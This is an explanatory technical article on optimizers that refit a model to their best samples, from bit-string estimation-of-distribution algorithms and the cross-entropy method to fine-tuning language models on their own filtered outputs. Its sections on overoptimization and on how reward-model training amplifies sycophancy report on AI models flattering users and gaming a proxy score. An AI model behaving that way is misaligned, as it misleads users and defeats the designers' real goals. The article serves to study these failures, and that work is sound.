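# Optimizers that fit a model to their best samples: when the loop amplifies scoring flaws or loses variety

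## How fitting a model to the best samples works

A fit-and-resample loop is an optimization or training procedure that draws samples from a probability model, scores them, refits the model to those that score well, and repeats the process with the refitted model. Engineers have used it since the 1990s to search for good bit strings and short routes, and AI developers now use it to train language models and computer-operating agents on their own best outputs. Two failures recur across these uses. If the score rewards something its designers did not want, every round makes that thing more common. The model can also narrow to a few kinds of output, even though others would have scored just as well.

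The simplest version only requires counting. Suppose the task is to find a good string of 30 bits. A probability model gives every possible output a chance of appearing, and the simplest model for this task is a list of 30 numbers, each the chance that its bit is a 1. All of them start at 0.5. A computer draws 100 strings from the model, scores each one, and keeps the best 20, called the *elite samples*. If 16 of those 20 begin with a 1, the first number becomes 0.8. The computer recalculates the other 29 numbers the same way, then draws 100 new strings from the updated model.

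A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, has the same role but is much larger. It assigns a probability to each possible next fragment of text, and the product of these probabilities for the fragments in an answer is the probability of the whole answer. Its adjustable numbers are the weights of a neural network, often billions of them. Developers can't set these by counting, so they refit the model by *fine-tuning*, which is further training that raises the probability of the chosen answers in many small steps.

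| Method family | What the model samples | What scores the samples | How selection works | What changes in the refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimation-of-distribution algorithms | Candidate solutions, such as bit strings | The function to optimize | Keep the better-scoring samples | The probabilities, in the simplest case one per bit |
| Cross-entropy method | Candidate solutions or simulated events | A performance function | Keep an elite, for example the best 10 of 100 | The parameters of a distribution, such as a mean and a variance |
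| Expert iteration | Moves in a game or steps in a proof | Search, together with the result of the game or a proof checker | Search finds better moves than the model would sample | A neural network, trained to imitate what the search found |
| Fine-tuning of language models on their own selected outputs | Answers to prompts, or sequences of actions | A verifier or a reward model | Keep the accepted or top-scoring answers | The weights of the language model |

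In every row, the loop selects on a *proxy score*, a measurable stand-in for the *true score*, which is what the designers want. A *verifier* is a proxy that accepts or rejects outputs, such as an answer key, a set of unit tests, or a proof checker. A *reward model* is a proxy that is itself a model, trained on human or AI preferences to give any output a numerical score. *Overoptimization* occurs when selection goes so far that the proxy score keeps rising while the true score falls.

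The last row covers a lot of current practice. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) counts the reward-model version among the most widely used and least documented methods in its field. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) describes using one round of the cycle to train a vision-language model for physical tasks. The developers drew four reasoning attempts per question, filtered them down to about a million examples, and used these to retrain a clean copy of the pretrained model. *CUA-Master* (2026) describes a computer-operating agent trained over several rounds. In each round, the developers restart from the same base model and train it on all the action sequences verified so far.

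### Refitting by maximum likelihood

Refitting usually means maximum likelihood, which is choosing the parameters that make the selected samples most probable. For example, if sixteen of twenty selected strings have a 1 as their first bit, the maximum-likelihood fit sets that bit's probability of being 1 to 0.8, because that value makes a count of sixteen most probable.

Write s(x) for the share of output x in the selection and p_θ(x) for its probability under a model with parameters θ. Maximum likelihood then maximizes the sum over x of s(x)·log p_θ(x). The same sum with a minus sign in front is the *cross-entropy* between the selection and the model, and it splits into two parts:

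cross-entropy(s, p_θ) = entropy(s) + KL(s ‖ p_θ)

The cross-entropy is the sum of the entropy of the selection, which does not depend on θ, and the *KL divergence*, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero only when the two agree. Maximizing the likelihood, minimizing the cross-entropy and minimizing this KL divergence are therefore the same operation, which gives the cross-entropy method its name. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) finds the same loss in STaR, ReST and ReST-EM, three methods that train language models on their own filtered answers. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) derives it for *rejection-sampling fine-tuning* in general, which trains a language model on the outputs of its own that a verifier or reward model accepted.

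The order of the two distributions in KL(s ‖ p_θ) affects variety. The divergence is infinite if the model gives zero probability to anything in the selection, but putting probability on outputs outside the selection raises it much less. The refitted model therefore tends to cover the whole selection. A model too simple to match the selection will spread probability onto other outputs rather than leave out some of the selected ones.

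### The reweighting rule

Suppose for the moment that the model can match any selection exactly, and that samples are so plentiful that chance plays no part. Then the new model is simply the selected distribution, and a whole round comes down to one line. Let the *selection weight* w(x) be the factor by which selection multiplies the probability of output x. Then

p_next(x) = p(x)·w(x) / w̄

where w̄ is the average weight under the current model. Dividing by w̄ only makes the probabilities add up to one, so the shorter form p_next(x) ∝ p(x)·w(x) carries the same content.

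Selection schemes differ in the weight w they give each sample. Keeping the top fraction q gives weight 1/q to every sample above the cutoff and 0 to the rest, so keeping the best fifth makes each of those outputs five times as probable.

*Best-of-n* draws n outputs and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Let U(x) be the score quantile of x, the chance that a fresh sample scores no higher than x. For x to win, the other n − 1 draws must all score no higher, which happens with probability U(x)^(n−1). Since x can be any of the n draws, its weight is w(x) = n·U(x)^(n−1). *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) proves this formula in general terms. With n = 4, an output at the median has weight 0.5 and an output at the top has weight 4.

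The formula assumes that ties never happen, so it can be misleading when there are few possible outputs. If a model has only two answers, equally likely, best-of-n can at most double the share of the better one, however large n is. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives an example like this, in which the true KL divergence between best-of-n and the original model never exceeds log 2, while the usual expression for it, log n − (n−1)/n, grows without limit as n rises.

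Exponential weighting sets w(x) = e^(βr(x)), where r(x) is the score and β is the strength of selection. Training against a reward model commonly aims to maximize the average reward minus a penalty of 1/β times the KL divergence from the starting model. The exact solution, which real training only approximates, is the starting model reweighted by e^(βr(x)). *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) bases its analysis on this solution.

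Top-fraction and best-of-n weights depend only on the order of the scores, so replacing every score by its cube leaves the weights unchanged. *Information-Geometric Optimization Algorithms* (Ollivier, Arnold and colleagues, 2011) builds a general theory of such optimizers on this property. Exponential weighting also depends on the size of the scores, so one output with an extremely high score can take most of the weight. A scorer that ranks outputs correctly but exaggerates some gaps can therefore do damage under exponential weighting, though it is harmless under the rank-based schemes.

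If the weights stay the same from round to round, they compound:

p_t(x) ∝ p_0(x)·w(x)^t

Ten rounds of exponential weighting at strength β have the same effect as one round at strength 10β. Rank-based weights change each round because quantiles are relative to the current model, but their effect also compounds. Keeping the top fraction q for t rounds leaves the top q^t of the original distribution. One round of best-of-n moves an output from quantile U to quantile U^n, so t rounds are equivalent to one round of best-of-n^t. For example, three rounds of best-of-4 select as strongly as one round of best-of-64.

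Pooling data across rounds, as *CUA-Master* does, reduces the compounding of selection because each refit then targets a mixture of strongly and weakly selected samples. Restarting from the base model helps less. If the latest model produced the new samples, they still reflect the earlier rounds of selection.

Dividing the rule for one output by the rule for another gives the *equal-weight rule*:

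p_next(x) / p_next(y) = [p(x) / p(y)] · [w(x) / w(y)]

When x and y have equal weight, selection leaves their relative odds unchanged, however many rounds are run. For example, a verifier that accepts two different proofs of a theorem gives neither an advantage. This helps diagnose *diversity collapse*, the concentration of a model on few kinds of output. Selection is meant to concentrate the model on outputs with high weight, but it cannot make the model lose one of two kinds with equal weight. If that happens, the places to look for the cause are the sampling and the refit.

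Two samples that both pass a yes-or-no check can still carry different weights. In the planning experiments from *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025), a validator marked each plan valid or invalid. When a task had several valid plans, only the shortest went into the training set, and ties went to the attempt with less reasoning text.

### The covariance rule

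The reweighting rule follows single outputs. For a language model it is more useful to follow properties: the length of an answer, say, or whether it flatters the user. Let g(x) be any property expressed as a number, with 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no" where the property is a yes-or-no trait. After one round the average of g is the old average of g·w, divided by w̄. Subtracting the old average of g leaves

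change in the average of g = [mean(g·w) − mean(g)·mean(w)] / w̄ = Cov(g, w) / w̄

So the average of any property changes by its covariance with the selection weight, divided by the mean weight. *Amplification* is a rise in this average. It happens whenever the property correlates positively with weight among the current model's samples, even if the property doesn't cause the high scores and the designers never thought of it.

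The rule comes from population genetics. Price (1970) showed in *Selection and Covariance* that the change selection causes in a gene's frequency from one generation to the next equals the covariance between the gene's frequency in each parent and that parent's number of offspring, divided by the mean number of offspring. Robertson and Li had independently reached the equation a few years earlier. Price saw that it applies well beyond genes. In his example, students' chances of passing a course vary with IQ, and the course leaves IQs unchanged. The equation then gives the difference in mean IQ between the students who enter and those who finish.

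Shapira and colleagues derived the rule for language models without reference to Price. They wanted to explain *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to endorse what the user already believes even when it is false. Under exponential weighting, their first theorem makes the change in any behavior equal to its covariance with e^(βr), divided by the mean of e^(βr). For best-of-n the change is n times the covariance with U^(n−1). For a yes-or-no trait that a share p of the samples carry, the rule simplifies to

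change in p = p·(1 − p)·(m₁ − m₀) / w̄

where m₁ is the mean weight of the carriers and m₀ that of the rest. The factor p·(1 − p) is small when a trait is very rare or nearly universal, and a trait the model never produces cannot rise through selection at all.

The comparison is between weights, which average scores can predict poorly. Under weak selection the two agree, and the trait becomes more common if its carriers have the higher mean score. Under strong exponential weighting, as Shapira and colleagues point out, a few carriers with extremely high scores can dominate m₁, so sycophancy may increase even though sycophantic answers score worse on average. A developer who checks only the average reward of good and bad answers can therefore be wrong about whether a trait will increase or decrease.

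A worked example gives a feel for the speed. Suppose 5% of a model's samples carry some trait, and carriers have 1.5 times the weight of the rest. In the first round the covariance is 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.5, or about 0.024, and the mean weight is 1.025. The share rises by 2.3 percentage points, to 7.3%, which would be easy to overlook. But every round multiplies the odds of the trait by 1.5. Ten rounds multiply them by about 57.7, from 1 in 19 to roughly 3 to 1:

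| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of samples with the trait | 5% | 7% | 11% | 29% | 57% | 75% |

The trait's share passes one half between the seventh and eighth rounds. Starting the trait at one sample in a thousand would delay that point only to about the seventeenth round. A smaller advantage delays it more. With 1.05 times the weight, a trait that starts at 5% needs about 60 rounds to reach one half. These figures assume that the advantage stays constant, but in a real loop it can shrink or grow as the samples change.

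### Chance and the limits of the model

In real loops, finite sampling and imperfect model fitting cause change in addition to selection. Price's full equation, from population genetics, has a further term for offspring that differ from their parents, and Price noted that random drift enters through that term. In *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, Frank (2025) starts from this equation and divides the change in any learning algorithm into a part driven by performance, a bias, and noise that averages to zero. He presents the division as bookkeeping and makes no empirical claim for it, but diagnosing a failed loop requires this kind of bookkeeping.

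Finite sampling produces *genetic drift*, which changes frequencies at random even without selection. Suppose one kind of output makes up 5% of a model's samples and has exactly average weight. If each refit uses 20 selected samples, there is a 36% chance that none of them is of this kind. Averaged over many runs, its share stays the same, but in the runs where it disappears, a model that copies sample frequencies gives it probability zero and never produces it again. Over many rounds, drift can remove variety that the score never penalized, at a rate that depends on the number of samples.

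The problem goes away with unlimited samples. Ollivier and colleagues proved that their sampled algorithms approach the ideal update as the sample grows. Their proof gives no explicit sufficient sample size, and they presume it would be larger than the sizes people use. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* identifies a related problem in language models, where rejection-sampling fine-tuning on a fixed pool of accepted answers can overfit to that pool.

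Fitting a model to the selected samples can itself change their distribution, even when samples are unlimited. For example, if selection keeps only the two-bit strings 00 and 11, in equal numbers, a model that stores one probability per bit sets both probabilities to 0.5, because each bit is 1 in half of the strings. The model then produces 01 or 10 half the time, so the share of strings with matching bits falls from 100% after selection back to 50%.

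For exponential families, a large class of simple models, we can say exactly which properties of the selected samples survive the fitting. Such a model stores the averages of a fixed list of statistics, such as the share of 1s at each position for independent bits, or the mean and the mean square for a bell curve. Ollivier and colleagues show that each stored average changes at a rate equal to the statistic's covariance with the weight. The covariance rule therefore holds for every statistic on the list, but a property outside it, such as whether two bits match, may change differently. A neural network has no such short list, so developers have to measure what it carries over from the selected answers to other prompts.

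The way the refit is calculated can also reduce variety. Many users of the cross-entropy method smooth the update by moving the parameters only part of the way toward those of the elite. For example, if samples come from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and the score rises steadily with x, the top 5% have a mean of about 2.06 and a variance of about 0.14. Mixing the old curve and the elite half and half gives a distribution with variance 1.63, because their means are far apart. Averaging the variances separately from the means leaves out that distance and gives 0.57. Ollivier and colleagues trace the premature convergence of some smoothed versions to this kind of shrinkage.

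The loop can still improve its score. For the same framework, *Objective Improvement in Information-Geometric Optimization* (Akimoto and Ollivier, 2012) proved that any step size up to 1, where 1 is a full refit, guarantees steady improvement in a chosen quantile of the objective. This holds for every objective function, including a flawed proxy score, so the theorem guarantees progress on the proxy but not on the true score.

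### Refitting as a policy-gradient step

Refitting to accepted samples is also a form of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards for its own actions. If an accepted output has reward R(x) = 1 and a rejected one has R(x) = 0, the expected reward is the sum of p_θ(x)·R(x) over all outputs. Because the gradient of p_θ equals p_θ times the gradient of log p_θ, the gradient of the expected reward is the average of R(x)·∇log p_θ(x) over the model's own samples. This is the *policy gradient*, which the algorithm REINFORCE follows. Rejected samples add nothing to it, so it equals the acceptance rate times the average of ∇log p_θ(x) over the accepted samples. A maximum-likelihood refit would follow that same average without the acceptance rate, so the two steps point in the same direction and differ only in length, as Corrêa and colleagues and *Limite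 1B* (2026) prove.

The match with reinforcement learning is exact only while the model being trained is still the one that produced the samples. *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning* (Qin and Springenberg, 2025) explains that fine-tuning on filtered data maximizes a lower bound on the expected reward, and that this bound becomes looser as the model moves away from the one that generated the data. A loop that takes many training steps on one batch therefore drifts away from reinforcement learning, while one that frequently resamples stays close to it. Old samples in the pool also complicate the match. Corrêa and colleagues show that they add terms weighted by the ratio between their probabilities under the new and the old model.

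Because of this link, some findings about reinforcement learning apply to the loop directly. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained language models on mathematics, science questions and tool use, then measured forgetting on unrelated tests. Models trained by reinforcement learning on their own samples forgot little, while models fine-tuned on outside answers forgot much more for the same gain on the new task. The KL divergence from the original model, measured on the new task, predicted forgetting fairly well, with an R² of 0.71 for language models and 0.96 in a small digit-recognition task. The comparison included REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0, which is the loop with a fresh batch at every step. It also moved the model less than training on outside answers did. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute this to the sampling, because a model that trains on its own outputs can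 only shift probability among things it already produces.

The link also means that a filter acts as a reward function even if nobody wrote one down. Corrêa and colleagues give the example of chatbot users who publish only the answers that worked for them, which developers then collect from the web to train the next model. In their simulation, a program that checked plans took the place of the users, and the number of planning problems a small language model could solve more than doubled after five rounds. Real users choose what to publish for many reasons besides correctness, and any trait that is more common in the answers they publish has a positive covariance with the weight.

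## Probability vectors over bit strings: variety lost by chance

The first fit-and-resample loops on bit strings grew out of genetic algorithms. A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidate strings and breeds new ones from those that score well, mainly by *crossover*, which joins part of one parent string to part of another. The population implicitly records which bit values go with good scores. Baluja (1994), in *Population-Based Incremental Learning*, made this record explicit by storing one probability per position and drawing new strings from those probabilities instead of breeding them from parents. He compared the method with a standard genetic algorithm on twelve problems and also described a class of problems on which the genetic algorithm may do better.

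Mühlenbein and Paaß (1996), in *From recombination of genes to the estimation of distributions*, came to a similar idea while working on a different problem, predicting how quickly a population improves under selection. This requires the variance of the scores, which is hard to calculate when crossover produces the strings. Estimating a distribution from the selected strings and sampling from it makes the mathematics easier. Researchers also hoped that an algorithm that learned which bits belong together could spare users of genetic algorithms from choosing a crossover operator by hand. Shapiro (2002), in *Scaling of Probability-Based Optimization Algorithms*, describes this hope as a motivation for the whole field but points to some evidence against it.

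### Three ways to update the probabilities

The simplest of these algorithms treat the bits as independent. They start every position at 0.5 and differ only in how they update it.

- The univariate marginal distribution algorithm (UMDA) is the counting method of the 30-bit example above, with λ strings drawn and the best μ kept.
- Population-based incremental learning (PBIL) moves only part of the way. The new probability is (1 − ρ) times the old one plus ρ times the share of 1s among the selected strings, where ρ is the *learning rate*. Setting ρ = 1 gives UMDA.
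- The compact genetic algorithm draws just two strings. Wherever they differ, it moves the probability by 1/K toward the bit of the better string. K is called the hypothetical population size, because a large K has much the same effect as a large population.

The cross-entropy method began as a way to estimate the probability of rare events, and it also has a version for continuous variables. Doerr and Zheng (2019) point out in *Sharp Bounds for Genetic Drift in EDAs* that its basic form for bit strings is PBIL with a learning rate that may change over time.

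### A ten-bit example

*A Tutorial on the Cross-Entropy Method* (De Boer, Kroese and colleagues, 2005) applies the UMDA update to a small decoding problem. The hidden string is 1111100000, and a guess's score is the number of positions it gets right. Each round draws 50 guesses and refits the probability vector to the best 5.

| Round | Lowest elite score | Probability of a 1 at positions 1 to 10 |
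|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.5 at every position |
| 1 | 7 | 0.6, 0.4, 0.8, 0.4, 1, 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 9 | 0.8, 0.8, 1, 0.8, 1, 0, 0, 0.4, 0, 0 |
| 3 | 10 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |

The loop finds the string in three rounds. After the first round, the probabilities at positions 5, 6, 9 and 10 are already exactly 0 or 1, and all four happen to be right. Positions 2 and 4 move the wrong way in that round, from 0.5 to 0.4, and recover only because some of the elites still have a 1 there. If position 2 had been 0 in all five elites, its probability would have stayed at 0 and the loop could never have found the string.

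Suppose the string had an eleventh bit that the score ignores. Each elite has a 1 there with probability one half, so the chance that all five agree is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 1/16. If they agree, the loop fixes the bit in round one purely by chance. With ten such bits, the chance of fixing at least one in the first round is 48%.

Selection partly protects bits that do affect the score, but less so as strings get longer. In the ten-bit problem, the first elites matched the target at 7.6 positions on average, so the chance of fixing at least one position at the wrong value in round one is below 1%. On a string of 100 bits, the best 5 of 50 random guesses match only about 58 or 59 positions. Each position then has about a 1.2% chance of being wrong in all five elites, and the chance that this happens to at least one position in the first round is roughly 70%.

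### How fast drift removes variety

This is genetic drift. Its average speed is easy to derive for a *neutral* bit, one with no effect on the score. Let p be the current probability that the bit is 1. We can measure variety by p(1 − p), which is half the chance that two new samples differ at that position. It equals 1/4 at p = 0.5 and 0 once the bit is fixed.

UMDA sets the new probability p′ to the share of 1s among μ selected strings. Because the bit is neutral, selection is blind to it, and those μ bits are independent draws with probability p. So p′ has mean p and variance p(1 − p)/μ, which gives

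E[p′(1 − p′)] = p − p² − p(1 − p)/μ = p(1 − p)·(1 − 1/μ)

Each round multiplies the expected variety by 1 − 1/μ, even though the expected value of p doesn't change. With 5 elites, the expected variety falls 20% per round, so 11% is left after ten rounds. With 100 elites, it takes 69 rounds to lose half.

Doerr and Dufay (2022), in *General Univariate Estimation-of-Distribution Algorithms*, prove an exact version of this for a family that includes all three algorithms. In PBIL the factor is 1 − ρ²/μ, and in the compact genetic algorithm it is 1 − 2/K². Because the learning rate ρ is squared, halving it cuts the loss from drift in each round to a quarter but only halves the effect of selection.

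Doerr and Zheng proved bounds, sharp up to constant factors, on how long a run takes to lose a bit. The expected number of rounds before a neutral bit becomes fixed grows in proportion to μ in UMDA and to K² in the compact genetic algorithm. In PBIL with ρ below 1, the probability never reaches exactly 0 or 1, but after an expected number of rounds proportional to μ/ρ², it gets so close, and keeps moving closer so fast, that the algorithm samples the same value forever.

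This last result shows that smoothing the updates with a constant learning rate only postpones the loss of neutral bits. At ρ = 0.7, for example, the loss takes roughly twice as many rounds. This qualifies the common advice to smooth updates. De Boer and colleagues recommend a learning rate between 0.4 and 0.9 because smoothing keeps the probabilities from reaching exactly 0 or 1, and they found that it worked better in practice.

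Doerr and Zheng also give a bound for choosing K in advance. Suppose the compact genetic algorithm has a budget of F score evaluations on strings of D bits. If K is at least 4·√(F·ln(20D)), then with probability at least 90% no neutral bit leaves the range from 1/4 to 3/4 within the budget. For 100 bits and 10,000 evaluations, this gives a K of about 1,100. If one value of a bit is never worse than the other, the bit may move toward that value, but with the same probability no such bit leaves the range in the opposite direction. *Improved Runtime Analysis of a Multi-Valued Compact Genetic Algorithm* (2025) extends this kind of control to variables with more than two values.

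### How many samples a problem needs

Whether drift does harm depends on whether selection can act before it. Two standard test functions mark the extremes. *OneMax* scores a string by its number of 1s, so every bit always gives some signal. *Needle* gives one string a high score and every other string the same low score, so there is no signal until the loop happens to draw the high-scoring string.

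On OneMax, the other n − 1 bits add noise of size about √n to the comparison between two strings, which is large relative to one bit's own contribution. UMDA therefore raises each probability by an amount proportional to √(p(1 − p))/√n per round, according to an approximation reported in *Theory of Estimation-of-Distribution Algorithms* (Krejca and Witt, 2018). Selection needs on the order of √n rounds to settle the bits, while drift fixes them at random in about μ rounds, so μ has to be at least on the order of √n. Protecting all n bits from drift at once requires a slightly larger μ, and rigorous proofs, including one in *On the Choice of the Update Strength in Estimation-of-Distribution Algorithms* (Sudholt and Witt, 2018), put the boundary near √n·log n.

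Needle needs a far larger population. Shapiro (2006), in *Diversity Loss in General Estimation of Distribution Algorithms*, showed that the loop almost certainly never finds the special string unless the population grows at least as fast as 2^(n/2)/√n. With N strings per round, variety is gone after about N·n rounds, by which time the loop has tried about N²·n strings. It has to try around 2^n to have a fair chance of success, so the minimum population nearly doubles with every two extra bits.

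PBIL can avoid losing variety too early by using a tiny learning rate instead of a huge population, but on Needle this makes it slower than random guessing. Shapiro calculated that the rate must be below about 2^(−n) and that the time to converge then grows like 4^n, compared with about 2^n for random guessing. In his simulations with 8 to 12 bits, the rate needed for a given performance fell as predicted.

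*From Understanding Genetic Drift to a Smart-Restart Mechanism for Estimation-of-Distribution Algorithms* (Zheng and Doerr, 2022) collects several cases where drift doesn't ruin a run. UMDA solves OneMax in about n·log n evaluations even when its population grows only with the logarithm of n, well within the range where drift is strong. It also does well with small populations on *LeadingOnes*, which counts the 1s before the first 0. These versions keep every probability slightly away from 0 and 1, so a bit that drifted to the wrong value can recover. On OneMax, correcting that bit adds a point regardless of the other bits.

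I would not read much encouragement into these cases, however. 

Zheng and Doerr note that UMDA reaches the same running times with populations large enough to prevent drift, and they know of no problem on which strong drift gives a fundamentally faster search. The good results also do not carry over reliably between algorithms. In their experiments, the compact genetic algorithm behaved differently from UMDA on LeadingOnes. No theory covered that combination at the time, but *Runtime Analysis of the Compact Genetic Algorithm on the LeadingOnes Benchmark* (2025) has since addressed it.

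### What independent bits cannot represent

The search can also fail for reasons other than chance, as on a *deceptive* function, where the statistics of single bits point away from the best string. For example, suppose that in a block of four bits, 1111 scores 4 and any other string scores 3 minus its number of 1s. Then 0000 scores 3, and a string with three 1s scores 0.

Suppose the loop keeps the top quarter and has unlimited samples. At the start, each of the 16 strings makes up 1/16 of the samples. The top quarter consists of 1111, 0000 and half of the strings with a single 1, so the share of 1s at each position falls from 0.5 to 0.375. Refitting the model to this selection makes 1111 rarer, because the model can only produce it by drawing four 1s independently. Over the next two rounds, the probability of a 1 at each position falls to 0.157 and then to 0.002. The loop converges on 0000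 even though every selection included 1111, the best string.

A model that stored a probability for each of the 16 strings would converge on 1111 in two rounds, because selection multiplies that string's share by four each round, taking it from 1/16 to 1/4 and then to 1. But the model would need 15 free numbers for the block instead of 4, and that count roughly doubles with every bit added.

Models with dependencies between bits are a compromise, and Krejca and Witt describe several. MIMIC arranges the bits in a chain, where each depends on the one before. The *Bayesian optimization algorithm* allows any network of dependencies without loops. In each round it searches for a network that fits the selected strings well, estimates the probability of each bit given the bits it depends on, and samples new strings from the resulting model. Finding the best network is NP-hard, so the algorithm builds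 one greedily, and users can limit how many other bits each bit may depend on.

Drift also affects richer models. Shapiro proved that when all strings score equally, the expected variety, summed over positions, shrinks with each refit by the same factor of 1 − 1/N, where N is the number of selected strings. This holds for any model refitted by maximum likelihood to the latest samples alone, regardless of how its dependencies are chosen, so it covers the simple form of the Bayesian optimization algorithm.

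Dependencies also make the loss harder to see. Shapiro describes a chain model in which each bit is always the opposite of the one before. It can produce only two strings, 0101… and 1010…, but every position is a 1 half of the time, so checking single-bit frequencies would not reveal the loss of variety. Language models fine-tuned on their own correct solutions can lose variety too, and their outputs have far more dependencies than a chain of bits.

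### A failure that looked like deception

Drift is easily mistaken for a limit of the model. *On the Limitations of the Univariate Marginal Distribution Algorithm to Deception* (Lehre and Nguyen, 2019) introduced a mildly deceptive function, *DeceptiveLeadingBlocks*, which splits the string into pairs and reads them from the left. Each 11 earns two points, up to the first pair that isn't 11. That pair earns one point if it is 00 and none if it is 01 or 10, and the pairs after it don't count. Lehre and Nguyen proved that UMDA needs time exponential in the number of selected strings, and concluded that models of independent bits have difficulty with deception.

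The calculation for one pair suggests a different explanation. Suppose all earlier pairs are settled at 11, each bit of the current pair is independently 1 with probability p, and the loop keeps the top fraction q, with q at most one half. Strings with 11 rank first and those with 00 second, and together they always fill the selection. With plenty of samples, the new probability is p²/q, capped at 1, so p rises if it is above q and falls if it is below q. When the loop keeps the top fifth, a pair that starts at p = 0.5 settles at 11 in one round. If it starts at 0.15, p falls to 0.11, then to 0.06, and the pair eventually settles at 00.

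So the function misleads the loop only if p has already fallen too low. The last pairs are neutral for about n/2 rounds, and drift pushes the probabilities of neutral bits to the extremes in only about μ rounds. If μ is much smaller than n, many pairs fall below the threshold before they start to affect the score.

In *The Univariate Marginal Distribution Algorithm Copes Well With Deception and Epistasis*, Doerr and Krejca (2020) confirmed that the parameters caused the failure. With populations large enough to prevent drift, UMDA finds the best string with high probability in at most λ(n/2 + 2e·ln n) evaluations, or little more than one round per pair. The best known guarantee for classic evolutionary algorithms on this function is on the order of n³. By contrast, a model with independent bits fails on the four-bit block above even with unlimited samples.

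### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is a *margin*, which keeps every probability between 1/n and 1 − 1/n so that no value is lost for good. But a bit's probability can still drift to the wrong margin, where the better value appears in only one sample in n. Lehre and Nguyen's exponential running times are for a version of UMDA with margins. Margins also prevent the loop from fully converging. Even with every bit at the correct margin, only about 37% of samples are the best string.

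Larger populations reduce drift directly, and once they are big enough, running time grows roughly in proportion to their size. But it is hard to know how big is enough. For OneMax with random noise added to its scores, Zheng and Doerr found that the population sizes suggested by theory were about 1,000 times larger than necessary, which made running times too long by a similar factor. It is also hard to know how small a learning rate needs to be. Shapiro found that PBIL's rate must be small compared with 1/√n on a smooth function like OneMax, whereas Needle requires an exponentially small one, and a user facing a new problem doesn't know which case applies.

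Shapiro therefore tried changing the update itself. One version rejects some updates at random, with probabilities chosen so that the model doesn't tend toward the extremes on a flat score. It always found the special string in his Needle simulations, but these used at most 12 bits, so there were at most 4,096 strings to search. On the smooth function with up to 256 bits, it came within 1% of the optimum on average for learning rates between 0.1 and 0.4, where standard PBIL fell as much as 60% short. Choosing the rejection probabilities requires knowing exactly how the algorithm moves on a flat score, which is hard to work out for models that learn dependencies between variables. His other version pulls every probability slightly back toward 0.5 at each update. It is easier to generalize, but on the smooth function it needs a learning rate below about 1/n, a stricter limit than for standard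 PBIL.

Krejca and Witt report a proof that an algorithm of this type cannot both leave a neutral bit's probability unchanged on average and keep it near 0.5 in the long run. Preserving variety that the score does not reward therefore requires a deliberate bias toward variety.

Smart restarts remove the need to choose a population size. Zheng and Doerr doubted that an algorithm could adjust it during a run, because it is hard to tell whether an update came from the score or from luck, and unclear how to repair a model after drift has damaged it. Their method instead stops each run before drift is likely to have done much harm. It starts the compact genetic algorithm with population size K = 2, stops after a number of evaluations proportional to K², then doubles K and restarts with every probability at 0.5. Each run is allowed four times as many evaluations as the one before, so all the earlier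 runs together use only about a third as many as the current one.

On four test functions, with and without noise, the restarts were slower than the best fixed K but avoided the very long runs that a small K can cause. Zheng and Doerr also applied the method to PBIL on two graph problems, max-cut and bipartition, for which earlier researchers had chosen the settings by hand. The restarts found much better population sizes and solved the problems significantly faster.

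## The cross-entropy method in rare-event estimation and Tetris

On bit strings, the cross-entropy method amounts to counting the 1s among the elites. Reuven Rubinstein, an operations researcher, originally designed it in the 1990s to estimate very small probabilities. For example, a telephone company may want to know how often its network turns a caller away, which might happen about once in a million calls. Plain simulation is inefficient for this because, if the event has probability ℓ, only about N·ℓ of N simulated calls contain it, and the typical relative error is about 1/√(N·ℓ). Kroese, Rubinstein and Glynn (2013) calculate in *The Cross-Entropy Method for Estimation* that estimating a one-in-a-million probability to within 1% takes ten billion simulations.

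### Sampling a rare event more often

*Importance sampling* cuts the work by simulating from a different distribution, one that makes the event common, and then correcting for the switch. The correction is the *likelihood ratio*:

W(x) = probability of x under the original distribution / probability of x under the sampling distribution

Each sample counts as W(x) if the event occurs in it and zero otherwise. The average of these values is correct in expectation for any sampling distribution that can produce every outcome in which the event occurs.

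Suppose a waiting time follows an exponential distribution with mean 1. The chance that it exceeds 10 is e^(−10), or about 0.000045. If we simulate waits with a mean of 11 instead, 40% of them exceed 10. The likelihood ratios of those waits average 0.00011, and multiplying that average by 40% gives the original probability. Estimating it with a 1% error needs about 130,000 samples this way, compared with 220 million for plain simulation.

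The ideal sampling distribution is the original one restricted to the cases where the event happens. Every sample would then have the same ratio, ℓ itself, so a single sample would be enough. But writing this distribution down requires already knowing ℓ. Rubinstein's method therefore picks, from a family of convenient distributions, the one with the smallest KL divergence from the ideal. In the waiting-time example, that distribution has a mean of 11. His first version, from 1997, minimized the variance of the estimate directly, which usually requires numerical optimization. The solution to the cross-entropy version is often a simple formula, a weighted average of the samples.

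Fitting to the event still requires samples of it, so the method approaches the event in stages:

1. Draw N samples from the current distribution, starting with the original one.
2. Set a threshold at the score that the top 1% to 10% of samples reach, or at the target level if that is lower.
3. Refit the distribution to the samples above the threshold, weighting each by its likelihood ratio relative to the original distribution.
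4. Repeat until the threshold reaches the target, then draw a large final sample and compute the estimate from it.

De Boer and colleagues demonstrate this on a small network with five links, whose random lengths are exponentially distributed with means between 0.1 and 0.4. The task is to estimate the probability that the shortest route from A to B is longer than 2. Each round draws 1,000 samples and keeps the top 10%.

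| Round | Threshold | Mean lengths of links 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.25, 0.40, 0.10, 0.30, 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.51, 0.72, 0.12, 0.47, 0.34 |
| 2 | 1.03 | 0.87, 1.06, 0.12, 0.55, 0.44 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.22, 1.42, 0.12, 0.71, 0.53 |
| 4 | 1.92 | 1.68, 1.80, 0.13, 0.64, 0.52 |
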